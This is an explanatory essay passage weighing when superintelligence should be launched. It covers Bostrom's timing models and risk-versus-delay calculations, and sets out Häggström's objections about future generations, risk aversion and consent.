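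Some researchers aim to preserve the brain's structure without keeping the tissue alive. In 2018 the company 21st Century Medicine won a prize for preserving a pig's brain with its visible connections intact, using a fixative before cooling. But the fixative bonds the brain's molecules together, so the method is better suited to copying the brain in the future than to reviving it. The neuroscientist Michael Hendricks has argued that a map of the connections would still lack much of the information needed to reproduce a mind. Supporters reply that future technology may recover information that current technology cannot. That is possible, but only if the preserved brain still contains the information, and no current test can show that it does.

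### Whether it is better to arrive early or safely

People who have never heard of the singularity could also die because it came late. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligent machines could prevent those deaths as soon as they arrived, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million more deaths. But if the same machines might kill everyone, a delay that made them safer could save far more lives.

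Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that what the date means depends on whose lives count. A technologically mature civilisation could settle the surrounding galaxies, and by his most conservative estimate, every second of delay loses the chance for more than ten trillion people to live. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible might conclude that technology should advance as fast as it can.

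Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay that people could plausibly cause would use up only a tiny fraction of that time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. One percent of a billion-year future is 10 million years, so Bostrom thought that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, a singularity in 2300 is almost as good as one in 2045, provided that the wait doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

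That proviso matters because other dangers continue during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares those dangers with the risk of an unsafe launch. On Bostrom's summary of the model, it is best to keep waiting as long as another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the year's chance of extinction from other dangers. If that chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent and a launch is 90 per cent likely to be safe, another year is worthwhile only if it makes a safe launch more likely by over about 0.09 percentage points.

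The calculation changes on what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which holds that the people who matter are those who exist or will exist anyway, and that failing to create more people harms nobody. In 2003 Bostrom thought that someone with this view had to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive would die of old age before a singularity or a medical breakthrough arrived. He thought speed mattered because there was at least a small chance that one of these would come within their lifetimes.

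At current death rates, about 0.75 per cent of living people die each year. A year's delay therefore saves more of them than die during it if it reduces the risk of killing everybody by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Reducing that risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years on the first view and about 16 months on the second.

### Bostrom's case for arriving soon

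Bostrom developed the second view in his 2026 paper. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, an immediate launch gives a longer expected life than never launching when

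(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers reduce the risk. In his simplest model of timing, the best wait depends on the initial risk and on the share of it that safety work removes each year:

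| Initial risk of killing everybody | Falls by 1 per cent a year | Falls by 10 per cent a year | Falls by 50 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | no wait | no wait | 7 months |
| 20 per cent | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 per cent | no wait | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80 per cent | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

These figures come from applying his formula. A long wait makes sense only if the danger is great. It makes little sense if safety work is very fast, because people soon finish the useful part, or if it is very slow, because many people die while waiting for a small improvement.

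The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year. But most living people are young, and the daily death toll he cites implies a rate of about 0.75 per cent. With rates closer to 0.75 per cent, the best wait rises from eight months to about a decade when the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

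In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. The best strategy in these models is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also says a pause could go wrong by coming too early, driving the work into secret military programmes, or turning into a permanent ban.

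Bostrom notes that, other things being equal, old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch because they are less likely to survive a delay. Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. With remaining life expectancies from the American table, his formula implies that a man of 78 should want to launch within about six weeks, and a man of 20 should want to wait 12 years. Binder had already warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity.

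### Objections to hurrying

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so for him an early date is mainly a threat. He points out that Bostrom's models can recommend an immediate launch even when the risk is 95 per cent. (In the simplest timing model, that happens only if waiting would barely reduce the risk.)

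Häggström's first complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had done much to establish. Bostrom acknowledges the omission in the preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he writes that he had planned to analyse the question from the impersonal perspective too, but had left that for later work that "might never get done". He also says in the paper that its results don't support any particular policy on their own. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while still giving them influence.

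Leaving out future people is not obviously a mistake. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the EA Forum, rejects treating AI differently from housing policy, medicine or even war, an approach it says rests on the 2003 essay. But because there could be so many future people, anyone who gives them even a small weight should accept much longer delays than the 2026 models recommend.

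Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what living people want. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He offers no survey, but Bostrom agrees that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Some of Bostrom's models therefore give each extra year less value than the one before, at a rate typical of health economics research. In the simple choice between now and never, that rate lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to about 93 per cent. A much stronger preference for the years one already expects would lower it to 30 per cent or less. Studies of ordinary lifespans can't easily show which rate fits an offer of 1,400 years.

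Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. A calculation that favours a launch doesn't give one company the right to take the risk for everyone else. A vote wouldn't remove the conflict between a patient who will die this year and a healthy child, but it would give both some protection against a developer acting alone.

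Better medicine could reduce the conflict. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that treatments not involving superintelligence will cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Kurzweil's forecast for 2032 would have a similar effect if biotechnology and limited forms of AI were enough to fulfil it. People now alive could then wait decades for the singularity and would have much less reason to hurry towards it.
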